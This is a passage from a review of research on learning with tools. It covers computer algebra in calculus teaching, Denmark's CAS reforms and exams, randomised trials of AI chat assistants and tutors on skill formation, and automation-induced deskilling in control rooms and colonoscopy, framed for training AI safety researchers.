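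The experiment compared whole classes, two of about twenty students and one of a hundred. The small classes probably got more of their teacher's attention, which could account for some of the better understanding. *Retention of Concepts and Skills in Traditional and Reformed Applied Calculus* (Garner and Garner, 2001) summarises mixed results from other courses of the period. In 1988, Judson also taught concepts and applications before procedures. Her students calculated about as well as the control group and were more motivated, but they did not understand the concepts any better. Ganter analysed 127 calculus reform projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Those that used technology generally improved conceptual understanding, and their students' procedural skills were usually the same as in traditional courses or slightly lower. Overall, learning procedures later did little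 harm to students' procedural skills, but it did not always improve their understanding.

### What students remembered seven months later

Students take a final examination when they have just revised, but Garner and Garner waited seven months before testing what students remembered. At a large private university in the western United States, 782 students had taken applied calculus in the winter of 1997. Of these, 374 took a traditional course, with lectures, drill exercises and no graphing calculators in examinations. The other 408 took a "reform" course, whose textbook introduced each idea through practical applications. They worked in groups, mostly on story problems, and used graphing calculators throughout, including in examinations. The instructor also gave them some software, but their main tool, the graphing calculator, was less powerful than the programs in Heid's course.

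In the autumn, 57 reform students and 51 traditional students took a written test, with calculators allowed, and received $10 each. In one conceptual question, printing N copies of a book costs f(N) dollars, and students had to say what follows if f′(500) = 2. The answer is that after the first 500 copies, one more costs about two dollars. In one procedural question, they had to find the derivative of x e²ˣ.

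| Part of the test | Maximum | Reform course, mean | Traditional course, mean | Effect size (d) for the reform course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 32 | 14.9 | 12.4 | +0.5 |
| Procedural | 21 | 5.3 | 7.9 | −0.5 |
| Whole test, including mixed questions | 67 | 25.9 | 25.1 | No significant difference |

Each group remembered more of what its course had emphasised, and their overall scores were almost the same. Both groups had forgotten most of the course. Nearly three quarters of the students scored half marks or less, and the reform students averaged a quarter of the marks for procedures.

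Interviews with eight students from each course, all of whom had earned an A or a B, made the contrast clearer. Five of the traditional students said they couldn't explain what a derivative was, compared with one of the reform students. Another traditional student could still find derivatives and integrals but no longer remembered what they meant. However, all eight traditional students mentioned an important concept, that differentiation and integration are opposites, while only four of the reform students did. Students may notice this connection for themselves when they calculate a lot of derivatives and integrals, and may miss it if they spend that time on applications.

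Andrews had compared calculus to the piano, where pupils learn scales and chords before the "Moonlight Sonata". Garner and Garner conclude that the analogy does not necessarily hold, since the reform students understood the concepts better than the traditional students but were worse at the procedures. This conclusion is fair but limited, because both groups averaged below half marks and neither showed a strong grasp of calculus.

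The study compared students after the fact, without assigning them to courses at random. Fourteen of the sixteen students interviewed said they chose a section because it suited their timetable, which makes a large initial difference in ability less likely. But the second author taught the reform course and preferred that way of teaching. One or two of his students reported two or three hours of homework a night, while a student in the traditional course reported about one, so extra work may explain part of the reform students' better understanding.

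Heid's students almost kept up in routine skills, while Garner and Garner's reform students fell behind by half a standard deviation. The most likely reason is that Heid set aside three weeks for practice at the end, while the description of the reform course mentions no such period. The delay may also matter, because skills that students learn in three weeks could fade faster than skills they have used for fifteen weeks, and an exam at the end of the course would not show this.

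### Denmark makes the software compulsory

Danish upper-secondary schools had used computer algebra here and there since the 1990s, with restrictions in examinations. A 2005 reform made it compulsory in teaching, and written examinations then assumed that pupils would use it. *The Didactical Contract Surrounding CAS when Changing Teachers in the Classroom* (Jankvist, Misfeldt and Marcussen, 2016) quotes the ministry's rules, which required schools to train pupils to solve equations, differentiate and integrate with software. The rules also said that pupils should use the software to learn skills, form concepts and do the harder computations, but they did not explain in detail how teachers were to achieve this.

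Teachers decided for themselves when to introduce the software, and their choices differed. Some schools kept pupils on pencil and paper until after Christmas of the first year, which is roughly what Buchberger would have advised. Others handed out the software on the first day. Danish pupils can take mathematics at C, B or A level, from lowest to highest. The written examination at B level lasted four hours. Pupils had only pencil and paper for the first hour, then could use any aid except the internet and contact with other people for the other three. They could hardly finish the second part in time without computer algebra, so it made sense for teachers to concentrate on the software.

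### The class that changed teachers

Jankvist and colleagues describe a B-level class that had used computer algebra from the start. In the second year its teacher went on leave and asked a colleague, Anders Marcussen, to take over and revise differential calculus with the class. Marcussen was experienced and had extra training in helping pupils who have particular difficulties with mathematics. When his lessons did not work as they usually did, he asked two university researchers, Jankvist and Misfeldt, to observe them.

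In the first lesson they saw, the pupils had to differentiate

f(x) = (√x + 3)(√x − 3)

Marcussen wanted to show that one route to the answer can check another. The product rule gives a sum of two fractions that simplifies to 1. Multiplying out the brackets first gives f(x) = x − 9, whose derivative is also 1. In their homework, most pupils had applied the product rule and left the result unsimplified. Only one had thought of multiplying out. When the class tried again without the software's commands, several pupils did not know whether a factor belonged above or below the fraction line, and some did not see that √x divided by √x is 1. One pupil multiplied out correctly to get (√x)² − 9 but did not replace (√x)² with x. She used the chain rule, a method for differentiating a function inside another function, and eventually got the right answer. The algebra took up most of the lesson, and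 the point about checking one route against the other was lost.

Three weeks later the subject was optimisation. On the electronic whiteboard, Marcussen worked out the radius of a 1,000 cm³ cylindrical can that uses as little metal as possible. He then asked the pupils to solve the same problem by hand for a can of 400 cm³. Several asked for a screenshot of the whiteboard, opened it in a drawing program, rubbed out the old numbers and drew in new ones. A common mistake was to replace the 2,000 in his working with 400. The 2,000 was twice the volume, so the right number was 800, and a pupil who had followed the derivation would probably have known that.

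For the next problem, about a box, they could use computer algebra as much as they liked. They copied the steps of the hand method and used the software for the algebra within each step. None of them plotted the volume and read off the maximum, though they could have.

In the third example, the pupils had to find where f(x) = x³ − 3x² + 4 rises and where it falls. They had a seven-step recipe that mixed software and hand work, but only one pupil in the class followed it all the way through. The derivative is zero at x = 0 and x = 2, and two pupils concluded that these were the "zeros of f", although f(0) is 4. When the researchers asked why they hadn't simply plotted the graph, one pupil answered, "You're not supposed to do that!"

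The three authors offer two explanations. The first is that the pupils had lost algebraic skills by relying on the software. The second concerns the unspoken expectations between a teacher and a class, which mathematics education researchers call the didactical contract. The first and second teachers expected different things of the software, and neither had settled the matter with the pupils, so the pupils put their effort into guessing what the new teacher would accept. The fractions fit the first explanation, and the screenshots fit the second.

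This case report covers one class, three observed lessons and a handful of interviews, and one of its authors was the teacher whose lessons had gone wrong. It has no comparison class and no account of how well these pupils did algebra before they had the software. "Loss" may therefore be the wrong word. Some of the pupils may never have been able to simplify such fractions, in which case the software hid a gap that already existed. Still, the case suggests a kind of harm that the calculus experiments could easily miss. The pupils' trouble with algebra, which the course assumed they knew, kept them from following a lesson about something else.

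### "Solve" as an object

Jankvist, Misfeldt and Sánchez Aguilar (2019), in *What happens when CAS procedures are objectified?*, tried to explain how relying on computer algebra software could change what pupils think mathematics is. They start with how pupils talk. The Danish for "I solve" is "jeg løser", but pupils had begun to say "jeg solver", from the English name of the software command. At the blackboard, when some pupils reached a point where the software could have finished the problem, they put brackets round the expression, wrote "solve" in front of it and considered the problem done.

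The article's theoretical part draws on work by Ed Dubinsky and others on how people form mathematical concepts. In this account, a learner begins with single actions on familiar things. To solve 7x − 3 = 13x + 15, a beginner adds 3 to both sides and subtracts 13x from both sides, which gives −6x = 18, then divides by −6 to get x = −3. After enough repetition, the actions become a process that the learner can run through mentally, shorten or reverse. Eventually the learner can treat the whole process as an object and think about solutions of equations in general without solving any particular one.

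With software, the pupil's only action is to type solve(7x−3=13x+15, x) and press a key. The pupil cannot reverse this action or break it into steps. If people build concepts by repeating actions, a pupil who repeats this one will form a concept of the command that includes very little about equality or variables.

Jankvist and colleagues expect that pupils would sort problems by what the software does with them. Linear and quadratic equations call for different methods by hand, but they look the same to someone who types "solve" for both. Differential equations have a similar command, "desolve", and some pupils take it for a special case of "solve", although the solution of a differential equation is a function and not a number. They also expect that pupils would find strange output hard to interpret. For an equation without solutions, the program may display "false". This is correct and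 informative, but a pupil who knows only the command cannot tell it from the result of a typing mistake or a failure of the program's numerical method. Finally, they expect that pupils would have less reason to think about a problem before starting on it, because trying commands until one produces something plausible takes less effort.

The tools had also begun to take over setting up problems. In one task, Danish fifteen-year-olds had to work out how much water a shower of 8 minutes and 30 seconds uses at 14 litres a minute. A pupil could type the quantities into the website Wolfram Alpha almost as given and get the answer, 119 litres, without deciding to multiply.

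The article is theoretical, illustrated with teachers' accounts, and calls for further empirical work. It does not measure how many pupils think this way. Hand practice gives students a chance to form the underlying concept, but it doesn't ensure that they do. The article cites Bodin, who found in 1993 that students who had correctly reached x = −3 could not say whether x = 10 could also be a solution. They had carried out every step without understanding what a solution is.

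### What Danish examinations have required since

Danish officials also became worried. In 2016 the education minister set up a commission on mathematics. Its proposals included examination questions on minimum requirements and more attention to keeping up basic skills, according to Madsen (2019), the ministry's subject adviser for the technical schools. As a result, the technical schools' highest-level examination gained a first part that allowed only an official formula booklet. In the general upper-secondary schools, the A-level paper *Matematik A* (2021) gave pupils two hours with only the booklet, then three hours with all permitted aids.

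New curricula followed in 2024. While they were still in draft, the Danish agency for education and quality (Styrelsen for Undervisning og Kvalitet) gave its reasons in *Læreplansarbejde om matematik i gymnasiet* (2024). It wanted fewer topics in greater depth, and less use of computer algebra. It planned to reduce computer algebra partly by choosing topics that support understanding over those that pupils mainly handle by computer. It planned to drop functions of two variables, because pupils did them almost entirely with software and had little chance to study them properly. Trigonometry came back as an introduction to proof.

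The examinations changed as well. Vestergård (2024), in *Nye læreplaner i matematik*, lists the time pupils spend on the first part, without digital tools:

| Examination | Before the 2024 curriculum | Under the 2024 curriculum | First written examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| General schools, A level | 2 of 5 hours | 3 of 5 hours | May–June 2027 |
| General schools, B level | 1.5 of 4 hours | 2 of 4 hours | May–June 2026 |
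| Technical schools, A level | 1 of 5 hours | 2 of 5 hours | May–June 2027 |
| Business schools, A level | 1 of 5 hours | 2 of 5 hours | May–June 2027 |

At B level in the general schools, the exam time without software has therefore doubled from the one hour that Jankvist and colleagues described. The last exam session under the old A-level rules is in December 2026, according to emu.dk's *Nyhedsbrev om nye læreplaner i gymnasiet for matematik* (2024). The new curricula also no longer require pupils to have computer algebra for a test in their first months at the school. Vestergård expected more classes to spend most of that period working with pencil and paper.

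Denmark has not banned the tool, and pupils still need software that can plot functions and manipulate symbols for the last two hours of the A-level examination. If a question in that part uses the word "calculate", they may set up the equation and solve it with the "solve" command. The ministry's guide for teachers, Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet's *Vejledning til læreplan i matematik A, stx* (2025), tells them to introduce digital tools early and to alternate them with pencil and paper. It also warns that pupils should not base their understanding mainly on computer commands, or use the tools to get answers whose mathematics they do not understand. The guide is more explicit about methods than the rules that confused Marcussen's class. If a question requires a particular method, for instance by telling pupils to use f′(x), a correct answer by another method loses marks. Otherwise pupils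 can choose their method.

These changes reflect what officials came to believe after nearly twenty years of compulsory computer algebra. They don't establish that the software harmed pupils' understanding, since the pupils, topics and teaching also changed over that period. If pupils get better at working by hand from 2027, it may only be because the examination now rewards it.

### Why these results can all hold

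Heid's students did well after using software first, while Marcussen's pupils apparently did badly. The two cases differ in what students did with the time the software saved. Heid's students spent it on the meaning of derivatives and integrals, then had three weeks to practise. Garner and Garner's reform students spent it on applications, and seven months later they were still better at interpreting a derivative, though worse at finding one. Denmark's 2005 reform brought the software into classrooms without rules to ensure that the saved time was used well, though some teachers no doubt did so.

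The teaching differed as well. Heid planned a whole course around the software, and knew from the start which work it would do and when the students would take over. The reform course in Garner and Garner's study had a textbook written for it and an instructor committed to its approach. Marcussen's pupils had two teachers with incompatible habits. A tool that works in a carefully planned course for 39 people may help much less in a national school system where every teacher improvises, and that difference would reflect the planning as much as the tool.

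The results may also depend on which skills the software took over. Students needed college algebra to enter the course that Garner and Garner studied, and Heid's college students had presumably learned theirs at school. Their tools did the new procedures, or helped with them, but didn't replace the algebra they had already learned. In the Danish class, the software did the algebra too, from the first day. In Buchberger's terms, algebra became a black box for at least some pupils before it had been a white one, which left them without a firm basis for calculus. This explanation agrees with the finding that children who already knew their multiplication facts lost little by reading answers from a calculator, but it is a conjecture because none of these studies compared students with strong and weak algebra under the same teaching.

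Finally, the researchers looked for different things. Heid tested concepts and routine skills when the course ended. Garner and Garner tested both after most of the learning had faded, and allowed calculators. Jankvist and Misfeldt watched pupils try to use algebra in the middle of another task instead of testing them. That is harder than a page of routine exercises and closer to how people use a skill at work. Heid's students might have struggled with it too, and Marcussen's pupils might have passed an exam that allowed their software.

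The experiments count against the strict version of Buchberger's principle, that students should learn the procedure before using the tool. Students can understand a good deal about derivatives before they are quick at finding them. His other claim, that they should carry out the procedure at some stage, has better support, since the students who were weakest at procedures were in courses that set aside no time for them. The first conclusion needs some care, because Buchberger's white-box phase includes the theory as well as the hand calculation, and Heid's students spent 12 weeks on something close to the theory. She postponed the calculation, but she did not let them use the software in place of thinking about what it did.

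None of these researchers varied only the order. Heid changed the amount of practice as well as its timing, with three weeks of practice in one case and fifteen in the other, and the two courses in Garner and Garner's study had different teachers, textbooks, homework and calculators. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign students to practise a procedure by hand either before or after using the tool for it, with the same teacher and the same hours of practice, and would test everyone without the tool some months later. The results would show anyone who wants to train researchers using Buchberger's phases whether a newcomer has to finish the hand work before starting on a real project.

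## Randomised trials of learning with AI assistance

Most trials of AI assistance are easier to interpret than the calculus experiments, because researchers randomly assign people or classes to work with or without a model. The trial closest to a new safety researcher's situation tested programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar tool while getting a job done.

### Learning a Python library with a chat assistant

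Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can start a slow job, such as fetching a record from a database, and do other work while it waits. After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. One printed a line every second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones. All participants had written instructions with examples and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request.

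Both groups then took a 14-question, 27-point quiz without AI, which covered reading code, finding bugs and the concepts behind Trio. The AI group averaged about 50% and the other group about 67% (d = 0.738 in favour of working without AI, p = 0.01). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. But with only 26 people per group, a rough calculation puts the true value of d anywhere between 0.2 and 1.3.

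The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time either. Its users finished about two minutes sooner on average (p = 0.39). The difference was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The time limit probably also reduced the measured saving, since four people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it.

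Shen and Tamkin ran four pilot studies before their main study. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Their last pilot, with 20 people, gave an effect of d = 1.7, more than twice the effect in the main study, so very small trials of this kind deserve little weight.

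### What the control group learned from its errors

The two groups differed most on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The median participant without AI had three errors, compared with one for the median AI user. Of the twelve people who finished both programs without any errors, only two had worked without the assistant.

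Some of these errors were typing slips, but others made people think about how Trio works. For example, Trio's command for starting a job, start_soon, needs the name of a function. Someone who writes start_soon(fetch()) instead of start_soon(fetch) has called the function too early, and Python stops with a TypeError. To fix this, they have to understand the difference between an asynchronous function and the object it produces when called, which they wouldn't need to do if an assistant had written the line correctly. This difference was one of the topics on the quiz.

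The trial did not test this explanation, though it is plausible and resembles the finding that children remember products better when they work them out. People without AI also wrote more of the code themselves, and may have read the instructions more closely. The researchers had not preregistered the comparison by type of question. Within each group, people who spent longer actively coding tended to score lower, probably because experienced programmers needed less time. A direct test would vary the errors, for example by giving some AI users code that contains a typical Trio mistake and having them fix it alone.

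### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they asked for. Six patterns covered 24 of the 26 people:

| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to find errors or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked a question or two, then delegated the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
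| Delegated all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the assistant write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33%. The twelve in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI. The participants chose how to use the assistant, and the groups have between two and seven members, so the table does not show that any pattern of use raised or lowered scores, or that an assistant does no harm if people use it well. People who ask about concepts may be better or more curious programmers. If so, the better half of the AI group should be compared with the better half of the group without AI, which must have averaged more than 67%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*,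 a 2026 paper on such trials, classes this trial as one that randomised access to AI and only observed how people used it.

The patterns are still useful as suggestions. The lowest scorers had the assistant resolve their errors, while the seven people who asked only about concepts met many errors and resolved them on their own. So if people learn from errors, they probably do so by working out what went wrong. The two people in the last row delegated the code just as fully as those who scored 39%, and differed mainly in asking questions afterwards. That habit would be attractive for a busy researcher if the result held in a larger group.

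Nine AI users pasted the assistant's code, and nine typed it out themselves. Typing took longer, but the two groups scored about the same on the quiz. These people also chose their own method, but the result gives no reason to make trainees retype a model's code as part of working "by hand".

### Experienced programmers in a hurry

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had three years' experience or less, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as "mostly junior" in its account of the trial. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The subgroups are small, but long programming experience did not seem to protect people who were new to this library from scoring lower with AI. The same may be true of good programmers who have never trained a probe.

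The trial lasted about an hour, and the quiz came immediately afterwards. Participants received $150 regardless of their score and were instructed to work as fast as possible. One AI user later admitted, "I feel like I got lazy", and others wished they had paid more attention to the Trio library. Someone who needed the library for their job would have had more reason to go back and study it.

The average result may also understate the effect of full delegation. Of the 25 AI users with a recording, only 16 asked the assistant for any code, while 21 asked for at least one explanation. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss because they require even less of the user.

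### Agents and later tests

*(Im)Paired Programming* describes a 2026 experiment that did use an agent. In it, 54 computer science students built a website. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot and had to write the code or adapt general snippets themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code and extended it to pass new tests, without the agent.

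Students who had used the agent understood their code less well. Among them, novices handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it, so a supervisor who checked only whether the code worked could not have told them apart. The students with the agent and the comparison group did about equally well at extending their code. The paper's explanation is that the agent wrote better code, which made up for the students' weaker grasp of it. This is a fair point in favour of agents, and it may hold for much routine work. Better code would help less with the deception probe that had learned prompt length, because there the code runs perfectly and the fault is in the design of the dataset. The comparison group also had AI, so the experiment cannot show how either group would have compared with students who had none.

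Other researchers have tested people again after a delay. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports on 55 students, 29 of whom could use ChatGPT for a coding assignment. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the assignment and the others 69%. On a quiz about the work, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the others 53%, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the students with ChatGPT had learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster. One quiz question asked students to recall a line of their own code, which favours people who wrote it themselves and matters little in practice.

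Trials with longer delays before testing have given conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a 2025 trial in which Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates read up on an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and those with access to AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on an unaided test of the topic. Most of the gain remained a week later.

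In the essay experiment, unlike the programming ones, AI took over work that the test did not measure. The test was about the essay's topic, and in the March version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes attribute part of the gain to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. Heid's calculus students may have gained from their software in a similar way. In the essay experiment, the gains among students with AI were concentrated in those who had it explain concepts. Those who had it write text lost their advantage once they had to work without it, although these students, too, had chosen how to use it.

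### An open chatbot and a guarded one

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomised how pupils used a model by building two versions that behaved differently (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; final version in PNAS, 2025). Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, the teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without aids. Every exam problem had a close counterpart among the practice problems.

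Only the practice differed. One third of the classes, roughly, had their notes and textbook. Another third had GPT Base, a plain chat window running GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with two additions. Its hidden instructions contained the correct solution and the mistakes that pupils commonly make, and they told the model to give hints without revealing the answer. Expressed as marks out of 100, the estimates for the average pupil were:

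| Help during practice | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base, the open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor, the guarded version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the open chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Pupils with the guarded tutor did 127% better than the control group in practice and about the same in the exam. The guardrails removed the harm, but pupils who used the guarded tutor showed no extra learning in the exam.

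The 17% figure reported for both this trial and the one with programmers measures a different thing in each. The Turkish pupils scored 17% lower than the control group, a difference of 5.4 marks out of 100 or about 0.2 standard deviations. The programmers scored 17 percentage points lower than their control group, a drop equal to a quarter of the control group's score or about 0.7 standard deviations. The programmers' loss was several times larger, although the Turkish estimate is more precise.

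The main cause of the loss was probably that pupils asked GPT Base for answers instead of working them out, rather than that they learned wrong methods from it. When the researchers asked it the pupils' most common question, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, compares problems on which the chatbot often erred with problems on which it rarely did. Its logical errors, by far the more common kind, lowered pupils' practice marks but had no clear effect on how they did with the matching exam problem. If asking for answers was the main cause, more accurate models will not solve the problem, and they could make it worse by giving learners fewer reasons to stop and think.

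Pupils with GPT Base did not believe that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. The programmers judged themselves a little more accurately, since the group with AI reported learning less than the group without it. Even so, a training programme should not rely on participants' own reports of how much they learned from working with a model.

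Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern in trials with 1,222 people. Assistance helped them at first but hurt their later performance without it (d ≈ −0.42). The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

### Tutors in ordinary courses

The Turkish pupils had about six hours of sessions in total, but several later trials followed students for much longer. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) describes one in Sierra Leone, and *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes another in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) compares course sections at the University of Maryland that were given a tutor with others that were not. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a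 randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), lecturers built AI tools for their own courses.

| Trial | Students | Duration | Outcome | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | 8 weeks | Mathematics test | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools | 2 school years | Mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
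| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates | 1 semester | Final grades | −0.37 |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 university students | 1 term per course | Exams without AI | +0.26 to +0.32 |

In Sierra Leone, which is short of qualified teachers, teachers used Gemini in about half of their mathematics lessons. They set the goals and wrote the opening questions, pupils worked through the material in pairs with one device, and the class then discussed it. Pupils tried to get answers out of Gemini in only 5% of conversations, and it mostly replied with guiding questions. The trial compared this whole way of teaching with ordinary lessons, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the model. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. Google estimates that a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06.

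The Tennessee pupils practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Like GPT Tutor, Khanmigo was set up to coach pupils and withhold answers. Scores rose slightly, but about as much as Oreopoulos and Low would have expected from the website without AI. However well designed, the tutor could do little for pupils who seldom wrote to it. Nearly all pupils tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

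Building the help into the practice may work better. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. In some versions of the exercise, pupils could move on only after several correct answers in a row. A week later, pupils who had both this requirement and AI help showed the most encouraging results, but their gains were only marginally significant and mainly on material they had practised.

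The Maryland result is the most worrying for anyone who plans to add a model to an existing course. Students in sections with the tutor viewed fewer course pages, were active on fewer days and participated much less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions (−0.90 standard deviations). Their grades were also lower. The estimate in the table compares sections of the same course, while the estimate across all courses was −0.29 and less certain. Grades measure learning less directly than an unaided exam does. If missed quizzes and discussions counted towards grades, students could have lost marks without knowing any less.

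Almost three quarters of the Maryland students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions. This category doesn't separate requests for explanations from requests for answers, although the two went with very different scores among the programmers. Fewer than 1% of requests were for feedback on the student's own work. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports a more hopeful study by one of the researchers, in which a little practice with another AI tutor may have helped middle schoolers who struggled with mathematics.

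The strongest evidence that AI can improve learning comes from the trial at 19 universities. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 55 classes in applied subjects such as statistics and machine learning to start using their lecturers' AI tools either immediately or a term later. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also worked on the Turkish trial. The tools included coaches that asked Socratic questions, tutors that set practice problems, and role-plays in which students had to draw information out of a simulated client. Most lecturers required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they saw an answer. Exam scores rose compared with earlier years and with the classes still waiting to start.

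Li and colleagues credit the gains to lecturers designing tools for students they knew. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Maryland lecturers also chose the course material for their tutor and could set it to answer directly or to guide. But they were adjusting one ready-made assistant, while the lecturers at the 19 universities built activities and decided where to use them in the course. The lecturers may also have designed tools that suited their own exams. Students most often praised the tools for practice and exam preparation, and good practice problems might have raised scores without AI. The estimates are also uncertain (the larger one has a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.59), and the trial was too small to show which kinds of tool worked.

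### Which step the model takes over

The calculator studies suggested that a tool does the most harm when it takes over the step people are currently learning, and most of these results fit that idea. The programmers who delegated their code were tested on that code, and the Turkish pupils who asked for answers were tested on finding answers. In both cases, the model did some or all of the work they would have practised on. The essay writers delegated some of the writing and were tested on the topic. The pupils with guarded tutors still had to solve the problems themselves.

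However, nobody has tested this explanation across all these settings. A proper test would give every learner the same model and randomly assign which step the model does. For example, some trainees might have the model write the training code for a probe while they look for flaws in the dataset, while others write the code and have the model look for flaws. Both groups would then take the same unaided test of both skills. If the explanation is right, each group should be weaker at the step it delegated.

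Leaving the step to the learner is not enough to produce a gain. GPT Tutor did this, but pupils learned no more than with a textbook. Khanmigo did too, but most pupils ignored it. Where students did gain, a teacher had usually planned what they would do with the model, as in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities. The essay writers are the exception, because they gained with an ordinary AI tool and no special guidance. They were also learning facts and concepts about a new topic, which a chatbot explains well, and did not have to master a procedure.

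The size of the gain in a trial also depends on what support the comparison group had. An AI tutor that asks sensible questions may greatly help a class with few qualified teachers, but help a trainee much less if their supervisor already asks such questions. The trials with the largest gains are therefore a poor guide to what a well-staffed safety programme could expect.

Someone learning to investigate a suspicious probe score needs to practise finding the cause. A trainee who asks an agent "Why is this accuracy so high?" has delegated that step, while one who asks what information activations can carry, and then looks through the prompts for differences, still has to find the flaw. The four programmers who kept asking the assistant to fix their errors took longer than anyone else, so they probably felt that they were working hard, but they learned the least about Trio.

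## Whether skilled people lose skills when a tool does the work

The trials of learning with AI tested people on something new to them. Many senior researchers, however, learned to write and debug experiments before agents could do it for them. They may get worse at this work if they stop doing it, and they also supervise newcomers. Psychologists were studying this kind of deskilling in control rooms and cockpits long before language models existed.

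### Bainbridge's argument

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automating a job can make the part left to people harder. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers who automate a plant leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic controls and takes over when something goes wrong.

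An operator who takes over from an automatic system needs skills they no longer use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of watching the automatic controls, an experienced operator may have become inexperienced again. Their knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. But operators take over only when conditions are abnormal, and then they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

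This argument applies to AI safety researchers only if they still have to step in when an agent fails, and agents fail too rarely for stepping in to give them much practice. The failures must also require skills that routine work used to exercise, and those skills must fade too far for researchers to recover them in time.

Agents still need help often enough, as at OpenAI, to give many researchers practice, but that practice will shrink as agents improve. Researchers also have more time than a reactor operator, who may have seconds to respond. Someone with a suspicious probe can spend a week going through the prompts and relearning what they have forgotten. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. But no alarm goes off, as it might in a plant, when a probe has learned prompt length. The extra time therefore helps only researchers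 who notice that something is wrong, and that ability may fade too.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Showing that a tool has made skilled people worse requires measuring their unaided work before and after they start using it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. A trial switched the tool on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

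The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations done without the tool (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

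Other things changed in those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex (odds ratio 0.69), but the researchers could not adjust for factors they had no data on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that these include how long the doctors spent looking. They may have hurried because they had more patients to see.

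In the study's second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI switched on, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Lost skill alone does not easily explain this difference. It could be chance, or the tool may have made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost, or the patients or working conditions may have changed in a way that lowered detection with and without AI.

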